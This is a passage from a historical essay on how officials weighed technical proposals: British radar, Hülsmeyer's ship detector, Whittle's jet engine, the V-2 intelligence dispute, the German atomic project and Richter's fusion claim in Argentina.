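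Dowding had wanted to know only whether aircraft reflected enough radio energy for a receiver to detect, and three men had now seen that one did. Pulses and direction-finders already worked for other purposes, so adapting them looked like an engineering task. The test had also used makeshift equipment, so there was good reason to expect much better results from a transmitter designed for the job.

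The sum was also small. If radar had failed at Orford Ness, the ministry would have lost £10,000 and a few months of some researchers' time. Watson-Watt kept his later requests in proportion to the evidence. The team detected a flying boat at 17 miles by late June and aircraft at 40 miles by July. He then proposed one full-scale station, followed by a group around the Thames Estuary if it worked, and finally a chain along the south and east coasts. The government authorised five stations, a much larger commitment than the original grant.

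A later demonstration nearly went wrong. In 1936 the air minister, Lord Swinton, visited the first of these stations, at Bawdsey in Suffolk, with Tizard and Dowding to watch it detect a mock attack by flying boats. Hanbury Brown, one of the three operators, saw no echoes until the visitors could already hear the engines. "A good sound locator would have done better," he recalled on Radar Pages.

The transmitter had been putting out too little power, and the station performed much better over the following days. Watson-Watt personally persuaded the head of the RAF to treat the system as "already proved". By then, officials could weigh one bad afternoon against a year of successful trials. If the Heyford's pilot had missed the beam on every run in February 1935, Dowding would have had only a calculation to rely on.

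### Hülsmeyer's ship detector

Three decades earlier, shipping companies had watched a more impressive demonstration of radio echoes but bought nothing. In May 1904 Christian Hülsmeyer, a 22-year-old German inventor, showed a device in Cologne that he hoped would keep ships from colliding in fog. He bounced radio waves off a gate ten metres away in a hotel courtyard, and the returning signal set off a few cartridges. Beside the Rhine, the device rang a bell when a barge passed several hundred metres away.

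In June, the Holland America Line invited Hülsmeyer to Rotterdam, where delegates from several Atlantic shipping lines watched the device from a boat in the harbour. Bauer found the minutes of their conference (*Hülsmeyer's early radar commitments*, 2004). The delegates recorded that the device had responded every time a vessel passed and that the trial had proved the principle "correct", although the device could not yet measure distance.

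The letters Bauer found suggest that the Holland America Line was interested in Hülsmeyer's device. In September, Hülsmeyer's business partner told the line that they had a more powerful version with a range of about two miles. The head of the line offered the same boat for a second trial and said that, if it succeeded, the company could fit the device to one of its sea-going ships, possibly a liner on the New York route. ETHW's *Radar Predecessor, 1904* states instead that the shipping lines were not interested, presumably because they thought ordinary radio messages would meet their needs.

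The second trial failed. At the next conference, in June 1905, a delegate reported that even the principle had "proved to be an error". Bauer suspects interference from nearby coastal radio stations, because Hülsmeyer's receiver could not pick out one frequency from another. The German radio company Telefunken turned down his patents that August, and he closed his business in October.

Hülsmeyer therefore had a recognised problem, a customer who had agreed to a test, and a possible sale that depended on the result. His partner had put in 5,000 marks, and the shipping line offered the use of a boat. But he had no one to pay for turning a promising trial into a reliable product, the stage that Dowding's £10,000 paid for in the case of British radar.

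The delegates also had no calculation of how strong an echo to expect, which may be why they blamed the principle when the problem was more likely in the receiver. The engineers at Bawdsey knew from earlier trials what they should see, so they looked for a fault and found it.

### The US Navy and the steamer on the Potomac

In September 1922 Albert Hoyt Taylor and Leo Young, at a US Navy radio laboratory in Washington, discovered the same effect by accident. They were testing high-frequency radio for communication across the Potomac River when a wooden steamer, the *Dorchester*, passed and their signal began to fade in and out. Within days, Taylor wrote to the Navy's Bureau of Engineering to suggest that destroyers stationed miles apart might detect an enemy ship passing between them in fog, darkness or smoke, and he asked for support to continue.

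The bureau never replied. Allison found no record that anyone there had discussed the letter (*New Eye for the Navy*, 1981). Stanford Hooper, head of the bureau's radio division, later explained that no suitable tube existed for generating such short waves and that he had little money and more urgent projects. Hooper had an interest in defending the decision, but the shortage of money was real. *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (Howeth, 1963) describes a sharp cut in naval spending after the great powers agreed to limit their fleets.

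Taylor had also made the letter easy to ignore by writing that it was "impossible to say whether this idea is a practical one", and Allison notes that Taylor and Young did not press the matter. The bureau had not asked for a way to detect ships and had set aside no money for one, and its officials had not seen the effect.

Taylor and Young tried again after a colleague, Lawrence Hyland, noticed in 1930 that aircraft disturbed radio signals too. This time the bureau approved the research but provided no funds (Parry, 2010, *NRL History*). That December, Taylor arranged a demonstration for Army officers, who had reason to care about air attack. Major William Blair, who directed the Army's signals laboratories and was working on his own detection method, objected that the technique did little to locate an aircraft precisely.

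In early 1934 the laboratory showed its work to the House of Representatives subcommittee that handled the Navy's budget. The equipment could now warn of aircraft dozens of miles away, but according to Invention & Technology's *The Road To Radar*, it could not locate them precisely, and its aerials had to stand too far apart to fit on a ship. The subcommittee still granted $100,000.

### What the unsuccessful demonstrations lacked

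The American demonstrations make the best comparison because the same laboratory showed two audiences much the same effect, with the same weakness. The congressmen could pay for the next stage of the work, while Blair had a competing project. But the equipment improved between 1930 and 1934, and military aircraft became a greater threat, so the audience's control of a budget is only part of the explanation.

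This explanation does fit the other cases. Dowding had money for development, whereas the Holland America Line wanted a finished product and the Bureau of Engineering had almost nothing to spend. A recognised problem seems to have been necessary but not sufficient to win funding, since the shipping lines had long worried about collisions and Blair about aircraft.

Having an official set the test in advance probably also helped. Blair's objection also applied to the Daventry test, which did not locate the bomber either. But Dowding could not easily raise it afterwards, because he had asked only for proof that the effect was real, and Watson-Watt had already explained in his memorandum how pulses would measure the range.

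## Expert reviewers who said no: the jet engine and the V-2 rocket

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone hoping to get power from the transformation of atoms "was talking moonshine". Physicists were then splitting atoms by firing protons at them. A single hit could release more energy than the proton had carried, but nearly all the protons missed, so the process used more energy than it released. Rutherford was right that nobody would ever run a power station that way. Szilard read about the speech in *The Times*, and his annoyance led him to think of a different method, the chain reaction.

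Some of the best-qualified reviewers in Britain made a mistake similar to Rutherford's when the government asked them about the jet engine and, later, about a German long-range rocket. Rutherford had not been advising a government, and his remark did little harm.

### Whittle at the Air Ministry

In 1929, Frank Whittle, a 22-year-old RAF pilot, thought of using a gas turbine to push an aircraft with a jet instead of turning a propeller. His commanding officer arranged for him to explain the idea at the Air Ministry. There he met W. L. Tweedie, a technical officer, and A. A. Griffith, one of the ministry's most eminent scientists, according to *World War to Cold War*, Nahum's (2002) study of the British aircraft industry. Griffith probably knew as much about gas turbines as anyone in the country. In 1926 he had shown that existing compressors worked badly because the air stalled over their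 blades, and that wing-shaped blades would do much better.

Whittle came away depressed. Griffith had found an error in Whittle's calculations and thought the design impractical, according to GE Aerospace's *Fight or Flight*, and the ministry soon rejected the engine in writing. Coar (2002), in *Frank Whittle*, says the reason was that no existing metal could withstand "the combination of high temperatures and high stresses". Nahum quotes a more favorable passage, probably by Griffith, which predicts that the gas turbine "will almost certainly be developed into a successful engine" once compressors and turbines had greatly improved. Neither passage mentions the calculation error.

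These objections were already standard. In 1920 W. J. Stern, of the ministry's laboratory, had reported that compressors were too inefficient for an aircraft gas turbine and that heat-resistant materials did not exist. He expected steam-turbine engineers and metallurgists to solve the problem, rather than "the revolutionary design of some lucky inventor".

Whittle thought that a jet avoided part of the difficulty. Whittle (1945), in *The Whittle Jet Propulsion Gas Turbine*, a lecture to engineers, gave three reasons:

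- The air at high altitude is very cold, which improves the balance between the work the engine produces and the work it uses up.
- At high speed, the aircraft's own motion compresses some of the air, with little loss.
- The turbine only has to drive the compressor, so only part of the energy in the hot gas passes through it and suffers its losses.

The aircraft of 1929 did not fly high or fast enough to benefit from a jet. At 250 miles an hour, a jet of the kind engineers studied in the 1920s would have burned about four times as much fuel as an engine driving a propeller. Whittle had in mind aircraft flying at 500 miles an hour in the stratosphere, so a reviewer had to accept a new kind of aircraft along with the new engine. In 1934 the Under-Secretary of State for Air was still saying that research gave no sign of the jet becoming "a serious competitor" to the propeller, according to a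 reader's letter in IMechE's *Dr. Griffiths and Sir Frank Whittle*.

Whittle applied for a patent in January 1930. The ministry had no official interest in it and did not make it secret, so anyone could read it from 1932. According to French, in *Archive*, copies turned up in laboratories across Germany after the war. Several engineering firms also refused to help. One of them, British Thomson-Houston, estimated that trying out a prototype would cost £60,000. In 1935 Whittle let the patent lapse by not paying the renewal fee.

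### Bramson's report

That May, two former RAF officers offered to find Whittle some money and took him to Mogens Bramson, a consulting engineer. Bramson doubted that any gas turbine would work, but his thermodynamics was rusty and he did not trust his judgment, so he spent two weeks going through the calculations. He recalled in the Engineering Case Library's *"This Must Be Done!" (B)* that his doubts disappeared when he saw that Whittle wanted the energy in the exhaust. Earlier inventors had all wanted it in the shaft, to drive something.

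Bramson found a firm of investment bankers, which asked for an independent engineer's report. Whittle wanted as few people as possible to know the details, so he insisted that Bramson write it. Bramson gave up his financial interest to do so, but he was already an enthusiast.

In *Report on the Whittle System of Aircraft Propulsion (Theoretical Stage)* (1935), Bramson considered an aircraft weighing 2,000 pounds and flying at 69,000 feet, and followed the heat through its engine. For each pound of air, the fuel added 628 units of heat. The turbine extracted 219 units to drive the compressor, and 225 were left to propel the aircraft. He then examined the two official objections.

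On materials, he asked how hot the blades of this particular turbine would get. The answer was 527°C, which he called very reasonable. At that temperature and the stress he calculated, an existing steel would stretch by only about 0.02 per cent in a thousand hours.

The other objection was that Whittle had assumed his compressor would be 80 per cent efficient, when most engineers thought he would be lucky to get 65. Bramson considered 80 per cent probable and was confident of at least 70. He also worked out what would happen if the compressor and the turbine were each only 60 per cent efficient, which was below even the critics' figure for the compressor. The engine would need to take in about twice as much air, and its blades would have to run hotter near the ground, but the aircraft could still fly in the stratosphere.

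Bramson listed the engine's likely problems in order of importance, starting with the roots of the turbine blades, and warned that the first engine might not overcome them all. He also wanted specialists to check the designs before anyone built them. The bankers put up £2,000, and Whittle's company, Power Jets, began work in March 1936.

### The first engine and the official contracts

Watson-Watt had borrowed a transmitter to show that radar would work, but Whittle had to build his engine before he could show that it would. When it ran on 12 April 1937, it immediately accelerated out of control, and it did so again several times. Whittle recalled that the people nearby ran away.

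Over the next four months the engine reached about three-quarters of its design speed. Its compressor was inefficient, its combustion was very poor, and Whittle called the tests "very disappointing". But it ran under its own power and proved easy to start.

Officials responded with surprising warmth. In June 1937 Tizard wrote a letter for the company to show to investors, saying that Whittle was very likely to succeed if he had enough money. All such schemes were gambles, he wrote, but this was "a better gamble than many I know of". In July David Pye, the ministry's deputy director of scientific research, proposed spending £10,000 in all to pay for tests and then buy the engine. The ministry later cut this to £5,000. In *Obituary*, a letter to *The Independent*, Furse (1996) says that Griffith had reported against the engine again in 1937 and that officials backed Whittle anyway.

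Nahum suggests that radar had made the engine more attractive. Fighters no longer had to patrol for hours waiting for bombers. They could stay on the ground until a warning came, but then they needed to climb very fast, even if that used a lot of fuel. Griffith's colleague Hayne Constant thought Whittle's engine would suit only short-range, high-altitude fighters, according to Grace's Guide, an online industrial history. By 1937 Tizard was looking for an engine for that kind of aircraft.

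In June 1939 Pye watched the rebuilt engine run for twenty minutes. The ministry then ordered a flight version and an aircraft to carry it. The aircraft first flew in May 1941.

Accounts differ on whether the ministry neglected Whittle. Fielden, who worked for him during the war, remembered "an atmosphere of official indifference" (*Obituary*, 1996). Nahum argues that Whittle received unusually generous treatment, since the RAF sent him to Cambridge and then let him work on the engine at full pay. Both are partly right, because the ministry invested in Whittle as an officer for several years before it spent anything on his engine.

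### Which objections were sound

Griffith was right that Whittle was too optimistic. Whittle later admitted as much about the 80 per cent figure, and his first compressor fell far short of it.

The materials objection was partly sound, because the metals of the 1930s were good enough to show that a jet engine could run but not to make one reliable. A turbine failure ended the tests of the second version of the engine, and in February 1941 a turbine disc broke up and wrecked the third. *Sir Frank Whittle* (Cohen and Knell, 1996) credits a new nickel alloy, Nimonic 80, with finally solving the blade problem.

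Nahum goes further and argues that the development was premature. Even in 1939, he writes, the metals, machine tools and instruments were barely adequate, and only the threat of war justified pushing ahead. Official turbine research likewise began in earnest in 1936, when there was "no fresh scientific evidence" in its favour but war looked more likely, according to *Hayne Constant*.

The technical criticisms made in 1929 were mostly fair, but the ministry was wrong to treat them as a reason to do nothing. If compressors and materials were the obstacles, it could have asked how much better they needed to be for this engine. Bramson answered that question in a short report six years later, using information that was mostly available to any engineer who asked.

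### Whether Griffith favoured his own turbine

Griffith wanted to build a rival design, a gas turbine that would drive a propeller. Its axial compressor would push the air straight through many rows of small blades. Coar points out that the ministry was already funding this research in 1929, and concludes that Whittle had run into "the not-invented-here syndrome".

There is little evidence that Whittle was turned down to protect Griffith's turbine. That turbine made little progress afterwards, since the ministry did not start a substantial programme until 1936. If Griffith wrote the letter that Nahum quotes, he also told a potential rival that engines of this kind would almost certainly succeed. The engine departments of Bristol and Armstrong Siddeley had no turbines to protect, and Fielden says they too turned Whittle down because of materials. In Germany, the head of development at Daimler-Benz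 refused to work on gas turbines as late as 1938.

A Rolls-Royce biography offers a better explanation, that Griffith was "almost certainly" pursuing perfectionist solutions (quoted by FlightlessParrot, 2021, in *A.A. Griffith and Whittle*, a pilots' forum discussion). Whittle's centrifugal compressor, which flings the air outwards, was bulky and less efficient than an axial compressor. But engineers already understood it from superchargers and pumps, and Cohen and Knell report that it gives a useful rise in pressure even when badly designed. The axial compressor was better in principle but much harder to make. Most later jet engines used one, so Griffith was right in the long run, but in 1929 he was comparing Whittle's engine with a better one that did not exist.

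He was still not a good choice of reviewer, because even an honest man could find it hard to see the merits of a design he had rejected for his own work. The ministry should have sought a second opinion from someone who had no turbine design of his own.

### The dispute over the German rocket

In the spring of 1943 the British government had to decide whether Germany was building a rocket that could hit London. Agents had been reporting tests of one on the Baltic coast since December. In March hidden microphones recorded a captured German general, Wilhelm von Thoma, telling another prisoner about huge rockets he had once seen at a test site. He knew he was being held near London and was puzzled that he had heard no explosions. Churchill assigned his son-in-law Duncan Sandys, a junior minister, to investigate. In June aerial photographs of Peenemünde, a research station on the Baltic, showed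 objects nearly forty feet long that looked like rockets.

Lindemann, who had become Lord Cherwell and was still Churchill's scientific adviser, did not believe in the rocket. British rockets burned solid fuel, and the specialists who built them assumed that a German one would too. On that basis, a rocket able to carry several tons of explosive to London would have weighed sixty tons or more and needed an enormous launcher, which nobody had seen. Cherwell thought the objects at Peenemünde were probably dummies, meant to distract the British from something more practical, such as a pilotless aircraft.

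R. V. Jones, a former student of Cherwell's who ran scientific intelligence at the Air Ministry, disagreed. He did not know how the rocket worked either, but he thought the question was whether the Germans had one, which depended on the evidence. Several independent sources pointed to Peenemünde.

The two men argued before Churchill and other ministers on 29 June 1943. Cherwell made the case that the rocket was a hoax. Jones replied that other intelligence showed Peenemünde to be one of Germany's most important research stations, and that no sensible enemy would invite the British to bomb it by staging a hoax there. According to Jones's memoir, *Most Secret War*, Churchill was delighted, and reminded Cherwell that he was the one who had introduced them. Jones had reason to tell the story in his own favour, but the ministers' decision to bomb Peenemünde is well documented. Nearly 600 aircraft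 attacked it on the night of 17 August. Estimates of the delay to the rocket range from a few weeks to about two months. The raid also killed several hundred foreign labourers.

Cherwell still wasn't convinced. That autumn Isaac Lubbock, an oil-company engineer who had been working on liquid-fuelled rockets in Britain, explained that liquid fuel would allow a much lighter long-range rocket. The solid-fuel specialists had barely considered this. The argument continued until the summer of 1944, when the British obtained wreckage of test rockets from Sweden and Poland. The V-2 ran on liquid fuel, weighed about 13 tons and carried roughly a ton of explosive. The first one hit London on 8 September.

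Cherwell had been right that the sixty-ton rocket did not exist and that a long-range rocket was an extravagant way to deliver explosives. He had also been right about the pilotless aircraft. It became known as the V-1 flying bomb, reached London three months before the V-2, and killed about twice as many people in Britain.

Cherwell dismissed the rocket because he wrongly assumed it would use solid fuel. Most of those who believed in the rocket made the same mistake, so they expected a warhead of five or ten tons, and officials planned for far worse destruction than the V-2 could cause.

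### Judging the wrong design

Rutherford, Griffith and Cherwell each assessed something close to the version of the technology he would have built himself. Rutherford considered the atom-splitting he did in his own laboratory, Cherwell considered a scaled-up British rocket, and Griffith judged Whittle's engine by his own idea of a good turbine. This is least true of Griffith, because he had Whittle's actual proposal in front of him and some of his objections applied to it.

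Experts are especially prone to this error because they know from years of work which approaches fail, and they assume that a newcomer is proposing one of those. Britain's solid-fuel specialists knew more about rockets than Jones did, but most of what they knew was about a different kind from the V-2, which burned liquid fuel. Bramson's thermodynamics was rusty, which may have helped him, since he had to check each step instead of relying on what engineers generally believed about gas turbines.

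A reviewer who says "It cannot be done" may mean that no design would work, or only that the design he has in mind would not. An examiner can reject any perpetual-motion machine without studying its design, because the conservation of energy rules them all out. No comparable law ruled out the jet engine or the long-range rocket. Cherwell's argument applied to only one kind of rocket, and it was too weak to outweigh photographs and several independent reports. If he had been asked to list the assumptions behind his disbelief, he would have put solid fuel near the top, and someone might have found Lubbock months earlier.

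### Counting the correct refusals

Judging reviewers only by their famous mistakes is unfair, because a reviewer who approved every proposal that later worked would almost certainly have approved many that failed. Inventors had been failing to build useful gas turbines for decades before Whittle, and the engineers who rejected those designs were right. Governments have also backed claims that a stricter reviewer would have rejected.

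Even a good reviewer like Tizard had mixed results. He supported radar and the jet engine, and he had the atomic bomb examined despite his doubts. But he was also enthusiastic about the Rolls-Royce Crecy, a very powerful piston engine for fighters that never powered an aircraft. Someone who knew only about radar and the jet would overestimate his ability to pick successful technologies.

The correct refusals also show that a sound refusal rests on a gap too large for any likely improvement to close. Wilkins calculated that the death ray would fall far short of the power it needed, even on generous assumptions. Whittle's compressor, by contrast, was short by perhaps fifteen percentage points of efficiency, and Griffith himself expected compressors to improve.

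In a case that close, a small test makes more sense than a refusal. Whittle originally planned to build and test the compressor first, which would have cost far less than a whole engine, and the Air Ministry could have paid for that in 1930. The test might not have helped him, though, because his first compressor performed so badly in 1937 that a reviewer who saw it tested alone might have thought Griffith was right.

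## Timescale, cost and rivals: why German officials did not back a bomb

The German government received one of the earliest warnings about an atomic bomb. In April 1939 Paul Harteck, a physical chemist at the University of Hamburg, and his assistant, Wilhelm Groth, wrote to Erich Schumann, who ran research at Army Ordnance, the German army's weapons office. They said nuclear physics would probably make possible an explosive vastly more powerful than existing ones. The first country to use it, they wrote, would have "an unsurpassable advantage over the others" (quoted in Weapons and Warfare).

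Harteck also wanted money. Popp and de Klerk (2023), in *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)*, quote his later explanation that "there was no support for scientific research in those days". The Army responded promptly anyway, opening a nuclear section under the physicist Kurt Diebner in June, four months before Roosevelt's Uranium Committee first met. Soon after the war began, the Army recruited Werner Heisenberg, a Nobel Prize winner and probably the best theoretical physicist left in Germany.

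In December 1939 Heisenberg reported that pure uranium-235 would make an explosive far stronger than any known. The following summer his colleague Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker identified a second possible explosive, the element later named plutonium. These claims were plausible and came from eminent experts, and there is little sign that the Army disbelieved them. But for two years it did not ask when a bomb would be ready.

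### The Army asks for a date

German officials had no pressing reason to ask about a bomb while they were winning the war. In *Nazis and the Bomb*, the historian Mark Walker points out that Germany conquered most of Europe with the weapons it already had. By the end of 1941, however, its offensive in the Soviet Union had stalled.

On 5 December 1941, two days before Pearl Harbor, Army Ordnance called in the directors of the institutes working on uranium. According to Walker's *Eine Waffenschmiede?* (2005), it asked them for the first time when the new weapons would be ready and whether they could help decide the war. Popp and de Klerk add that the Army was under pressure to concentrate on projects that would produce results within nine months.

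German scientists said that they could build a bomb in principle, but that it would take great resources and would not be ready soon. No honest physicist could have promised one in nine months. The Army handed the project to the Reich Research Council, a civilian body, which continued it on a laboratory scale.

Army Ordnance also wrote a long report for a review conference in February 1942. In *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?*, Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026) found that the report's introduction and conclusion praised plutonium as an explosive, but its technical chapters, based on about 140 secret papers, contained no work on it. Army Ordnance proposed building a reactor first and then considering uses such as powering ships. It could not yet assess the prospects for an explosive.

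### What Heisenberg told officials

On 26 February 1942 Heisenberg lectured to senior research officials in Berlin. Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, had declined an invitation. In *A Lecture on Bomb Physics*, Heisenberg explained a chain reaction by comparing neutrons to a population that grows only if births outnumber deaths. He said that pure uranium-235 would be an explosive of "unimaginable force", though very hard to obtain, and that the Americans seemed to be working on it. He gave no date, cost or size for a bomb, and spent more time on reactors, which could give ships and submarines an enormous range.

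The lecture seems to have convinced at least one minister, Bernhard Rust, who was in charge of education. Heisenberg later recalled that he and his colleagues had persuaded Rust that they had "absolutely definite proof that it could be done", where "it" most likely meant a bomb, and that this brought in the first large funds.

On 4 June Heisenberg briefed Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and several military commanders. Most of what is known about the discussion comes from later recollections. In a 1967 interview with Ermenc, *Interview mit Werner Heisenberg*, Heisenberg said the physicists could tell the government "with the best conscience in the world" that a bomb would take at least five years or so. He said they knew that officials would forbid any new development that nobody could use within about a year.

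Erhard Milch, who ran aircraft production, asked how long the Americans would need. Heisenberg remembered answering that they could not have a reactor before the end of 1942 or a bomb before the summer of 1944. He said the group had deliberately given early dates so that nobody could accuse them of failing to warn the government if an American bomb fell on Germany.

The physicists then asked for so little money that officials thought the sum ridiculous. Speer recalled in his memoirs that they wanted several hundred thousand marks and that he suggested one or two million instead. He also offered to build cyclotrons at least as large as the American ones, but Heisenberg declined, saying that German physicists lacked the experience. Popp and de Klerk call this answer "completely nonsensical", because one of Heisenberg's colleagues had worked with cyclotrons in California and Paris.

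According to Heisenberg's account to Ermenc, Speer later told the magazine *Der Spiegel* that he had not heard "much music in the thing". Speer waited about two weeks before mentioning it to Hitler, and did so casually because he did not want Hitler to order a huge effort. Both men had reasons to remember the meeting this way, since it let Heisenberg present himself as reluctant to arm Hitler and Speer as a sensible manager.

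The German Army had decided against a large programme months before the June meeting. The Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb* therefore gives Heisenberg too much credit when it treats that meeting as decisive and says that Germany abandoned the idea because of his scepticism. Speer did not end the research either. Walker's *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* (2024) describes his support as generous, though the money was only enough for laboratory work. The whole project cost about 10 million marks between 1939 and 1945, roughly a thousandth of what the Americans spent on theirs.

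### A distant date and a small request

Even if Speer believed everything Heisenberg told him, he had reason to turn down a bomb, because he needed weapons that would affect the war and expected it to be won or lost well before a bomb was ready. British ministers, by contrast, had heard that a plant costing about £5 million could produce the material for a first bomb by the end of 1943.

The long timescale alone did not decide the matter, though. In November 1941 American reviewers estimated that a bomb would take three or four years, not much less than Speer was told, and their government went ahead. The United States had far more money and labour to spare, and nobody there was demanding results within nine months.

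Germany did not apply its deadline consistently. The V-2 rocket cost about 2 billion marks, about 200 times as much as the uranium project, and did not hit London until more than two years after the June meeting. Popp and colleagues describe the rocket as a gradual improvement of a known technology. Its engineers also had engines and smaller rockets to show visitors, and they badly wanted to build it. Both the date the physicists gave and their lack of enthusiasm probably influenced Speer.

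The small request made that lack of enthusiasm obvious. Officials could assess a budget even if they could not assess the physics, and people who believe they can build a decisive weapon usually ask for more than laboratory equipment. Heisenberg told Ermenc that the physicists kept the request small on purpose, because they wanted enough money for their reactor but not so much that someone would say, "Now let's go for the atomic bomb."

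Small requests had worked for Frisch and Peierls in 1940 and for Watson-Watt in 1935. But they proposed a first test that would settle a specific doubt, and they explained what should follow if it succeeded. By June 1942 the German project was nearly three years old, and its leaders were asking to carry on much as before.

The scientists also had reason to fear making a large request. According to Popp and de Klerk, Abraham Esau, who ran physics at the Reich Research Council, warned them that too much talk of a bomb could get them locked up, and that they would be "lost" if they had not produced one after two years. Heisenberg admitted that the physicists were thinking partly of their own safety. Experts tend to give cautious estimates to a government that punishes failed promises, whatever they privately believe.

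### Whether the physicists held back

Historians have disagreed for decades about whether Heisenberg's advice was honest. Thomas Powers argued in *Heisenberg's War* (1993) that Heisenberg resisted Hitler by denying him the bomb. Paul Lawrence Rose argued in 1998 that Heisenberg sympathised with the Nazis and failed because he did not understand the problem well enough. Walker thinks the physicists gave cautious but reasonable advice and were "neither heroes nor villains".

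Powers relies partly on an April 1941 letter to Briggs at the Uranium Committee from Rudolf Ladenburg, a German-born physicist in the United States. Ladenburg passed on a message from Berlin that many physicists were working on a uranium bomb under Heisenberg, and that Heisenberg was trying to delay the work because he feared the consequences of success. Walker replies that the project's records are nearly complete and show no such delay, although he accepts that Heisenberg did not push as hard as he could have.

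The other famous evidence comes from Farm Hall, an English country house where British intelligence secretly recorded ten captured German scientists in 1945. On the evening they heard about Hiroshima, Weizsäcker suggested that they had failed to build a bomb because "all the physicists didn't want to do it, on principle". Otto Hahn, one of the discoverers of fission, replied that he did not believe that. In *Bomb Apologetics*, Bernstein and Cassidy treat Weizsäcker's remark as the start of a self-serving story. They quote a later letter from another of the ten, Max von Laue, who recalled that the group developed this version over meals and that he heard no one mention "any ethical point of view".

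The same recordings support part of Rose's argument. That night Heisenberg told Hahn that a bomb would need about a ton of uranium-235, and Hahn reminded him that he used to say 50 kilograms. Heisenberg admitted that he had "never worked it out", because he had never believed anyone could obtain the pure material. The German army's estimate of 10 to 100 kilograms was evidently not based on any serious study by the project's leading theorist.

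Popp and de Klerk have revived the idea that the scientists deliberately held back, and they extend it to Army Ordnance. They list a dozen oddities, such as the shortage of uranium for experiments when Germany had hundreds of tons of it, and conclude that so many delays "cannot be a coincidence". This inference is weak because a project with little money, rival leaders and low priority would also have missed many opportunities, and nobody has found a document that describes a plan to hold back.

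Their later article with Reed goes further, arguing that Germany had nothing like the Frisch–Peierls memorandum. None of its physicists gave the government a reasoned account of how large a bomb would be and what it would do, and no official asked for one. They conclude that the German bomb programme never started, and so did not fail.

If Powers is right, an adviser can stop a programme without lying, by choosing to give a distant date and request a small budget, because officials have nobody else to ask. If Rose is right, better physics might have produced a more persuasive case for a bomb. If Walker is right, officials asked a sensible question and got a fairly accurate answer, and persuading them to build a bomb would have meant misleading them.

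Walker's reading fits the decision of 1942 best. The Army applied its deadline before Heisenberg met Speer, and no calculation of critical mass could have made a bomb possible in time. Popp and colleagues themselves think a uranium bomb was beyond Germany's means. But they think a few plutonium bombs might just have been possible if a large project had started by about mid-1940, so the missing memorandum could have mattered then. Even in 1940, though, it would have gone to a government that expected to win without a new weapon.

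### Fear of a German bomb

American scientists feared a German bomb until the war in Europe ended. The Franck Report of June 1945, in a passage reproduced by Grimm Gallery, calls the knowledge that German scientists were working on the weapon "the main motivation" for the American effort.

This fear could make up for weak evidence. An official who doubted that a bomb would work could still fund one, because a failed project looked far less harmful than letting Hitler have a bomb first. The fear was also hard to disprove, since a lack of news from Germany could mean either that nothing was happening or that the Germans were keeping their work secret.

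Doubts could also disappear as warnings passed from person to person. Two weeks after Ladenburg wrote to Briggs, Szilard told another physicist that, according to Ladenburg, many Germans were working on the uranium bomb under Heisenberg. The sentence Walker quotes leaves out Heisenberg's supposed attempts to delay the work.

German scientists used the same argument with much less success. Harteck and Groth had warned about the advantage of being first, and in 1942 the physicists told officials that the Americans were apparently working on a bomb. Milch heard a date for it only two years away. But a rival's progress makes a programme more urgent only if officials think they can respond in time. The Germans expected the war to be over by that date, and they had no spare industry with which to compete.

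### Checking whether there is a race

In *Are you really in a race?*, Haydn Belfield (2022) calls the Allied fear of a German bomb a tragic mistake. He compares it with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American officials believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in building intercontinental missiles. His figures come mainly from *The Doomsday Machine*, the memoir of Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear strategy at the RAND Corporation.

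The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile in August 1957 and launched the first satellite that October. By the following summer, American intelligence was predicting several hundred Soviet missiles by 1960 or 1961. In June 1961 a new secret estimate put the number at four, when the United States had about forty. By then the United States had rushed to build its own missiles.

Belfield argues that in both cases well-meaning experts mainly helped speed up a dangerous technology, because the rival had decided not to race. He wrote for people working on AI, fearing that they might one day wrongly conclude that China was ahead and call for a similar sprint. He wants them to be highly confident that a rival is sprinting before they use that claim to persuade anyone.

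A reader identified only as Christian replied that this was partly hindsight, because nobody in the early 1940s could be sure what Germany was doing. Because a Nazi monopoly on nuclear weapons was possible, Christian argued, going ahead was the right decision at the time. Belfield had already conceded that the scientists were "arguably right, ex ante". Another reader objected that Belfield had chosen two cases that supported his view and said little about the opposite mistake, such as the American belief that the Soviet Union would need a decade to build an atomic bomb. Belfield answered that he had meant to offer a cautionary tale, not to show which mistake was more common.

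The reply is convincing for the first years of the war. An Allied spy who got into Diebner's office in 1940 would have found a military uranium project with Heisenberg as its leading scientist, so checking would probably have increased the fear.

It is less convincing later on, because any good library held some reassuring evidence. German journals published about 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, many by scientists whom a bomb programme would have needed. Peierls followed this literature for the British and concluded that Germany had no crash programme. In March 1944 Robert Oppenheimer examined a German paper whose authors seemed far behind, but he warned that it might be a deception. Popp and colleagues, who describe these checks, accept that no prudent intelligence officer would have treated them as proof.

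Better information had little effect even when people believed it. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, resigned after learning in late 1944 that Germany had no bomb programme. According to Belfield, no other scientist on the project did. The American missile build-up also continued after 1961. Fear of a rival had helped to start both programmes, but by the time it faded they had budgets, staff and other reasons to continue.

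## False claims that governments believed

The Allies were wrong about how close Germany was to an atomic bomb, but right that somebody could build one. Governments have also paid for capabilities that did not exist. Two well-documented examples are Ronald Richter's fusion project in Argentina and the X-ray laser, a proposed American weapon against Soviet missiles. Both had features that had helped true warnings persuade governments, including access to the head of government and tests that seemed to have worked.

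### Half an hour with Perón

Richter arrived in Argentina in August 1948. Eight days later he met President Juan Perón through Kurt Tank, who had designed one of Germany's best wartime fighters and was developing a jet for Argentina. Richter told Perón he could control nuclear fusion, the joining of light atoms that powers the sun, and give the country unlimited energy. Perón later told reporters that Richter had explained "all the secrets of nuclear physics" to him in half an hour.

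Mark Oliphant had vouched for Frisch and Peierls in a field he knew well, whereas Tank was an aircraft designer. Perón could have asked Argentina's own physicists, but he had fallen out with them. More than a thousand professors had resigned or lost their jobs in a purge of the universities after his election in 1946. Enrique Gaviola, who headed the national physics association, had proposed a civilian programme of atomic research and objected when Perón wanted the military to control it. The government lost interest in Gaviola's plan once Richter arrived.

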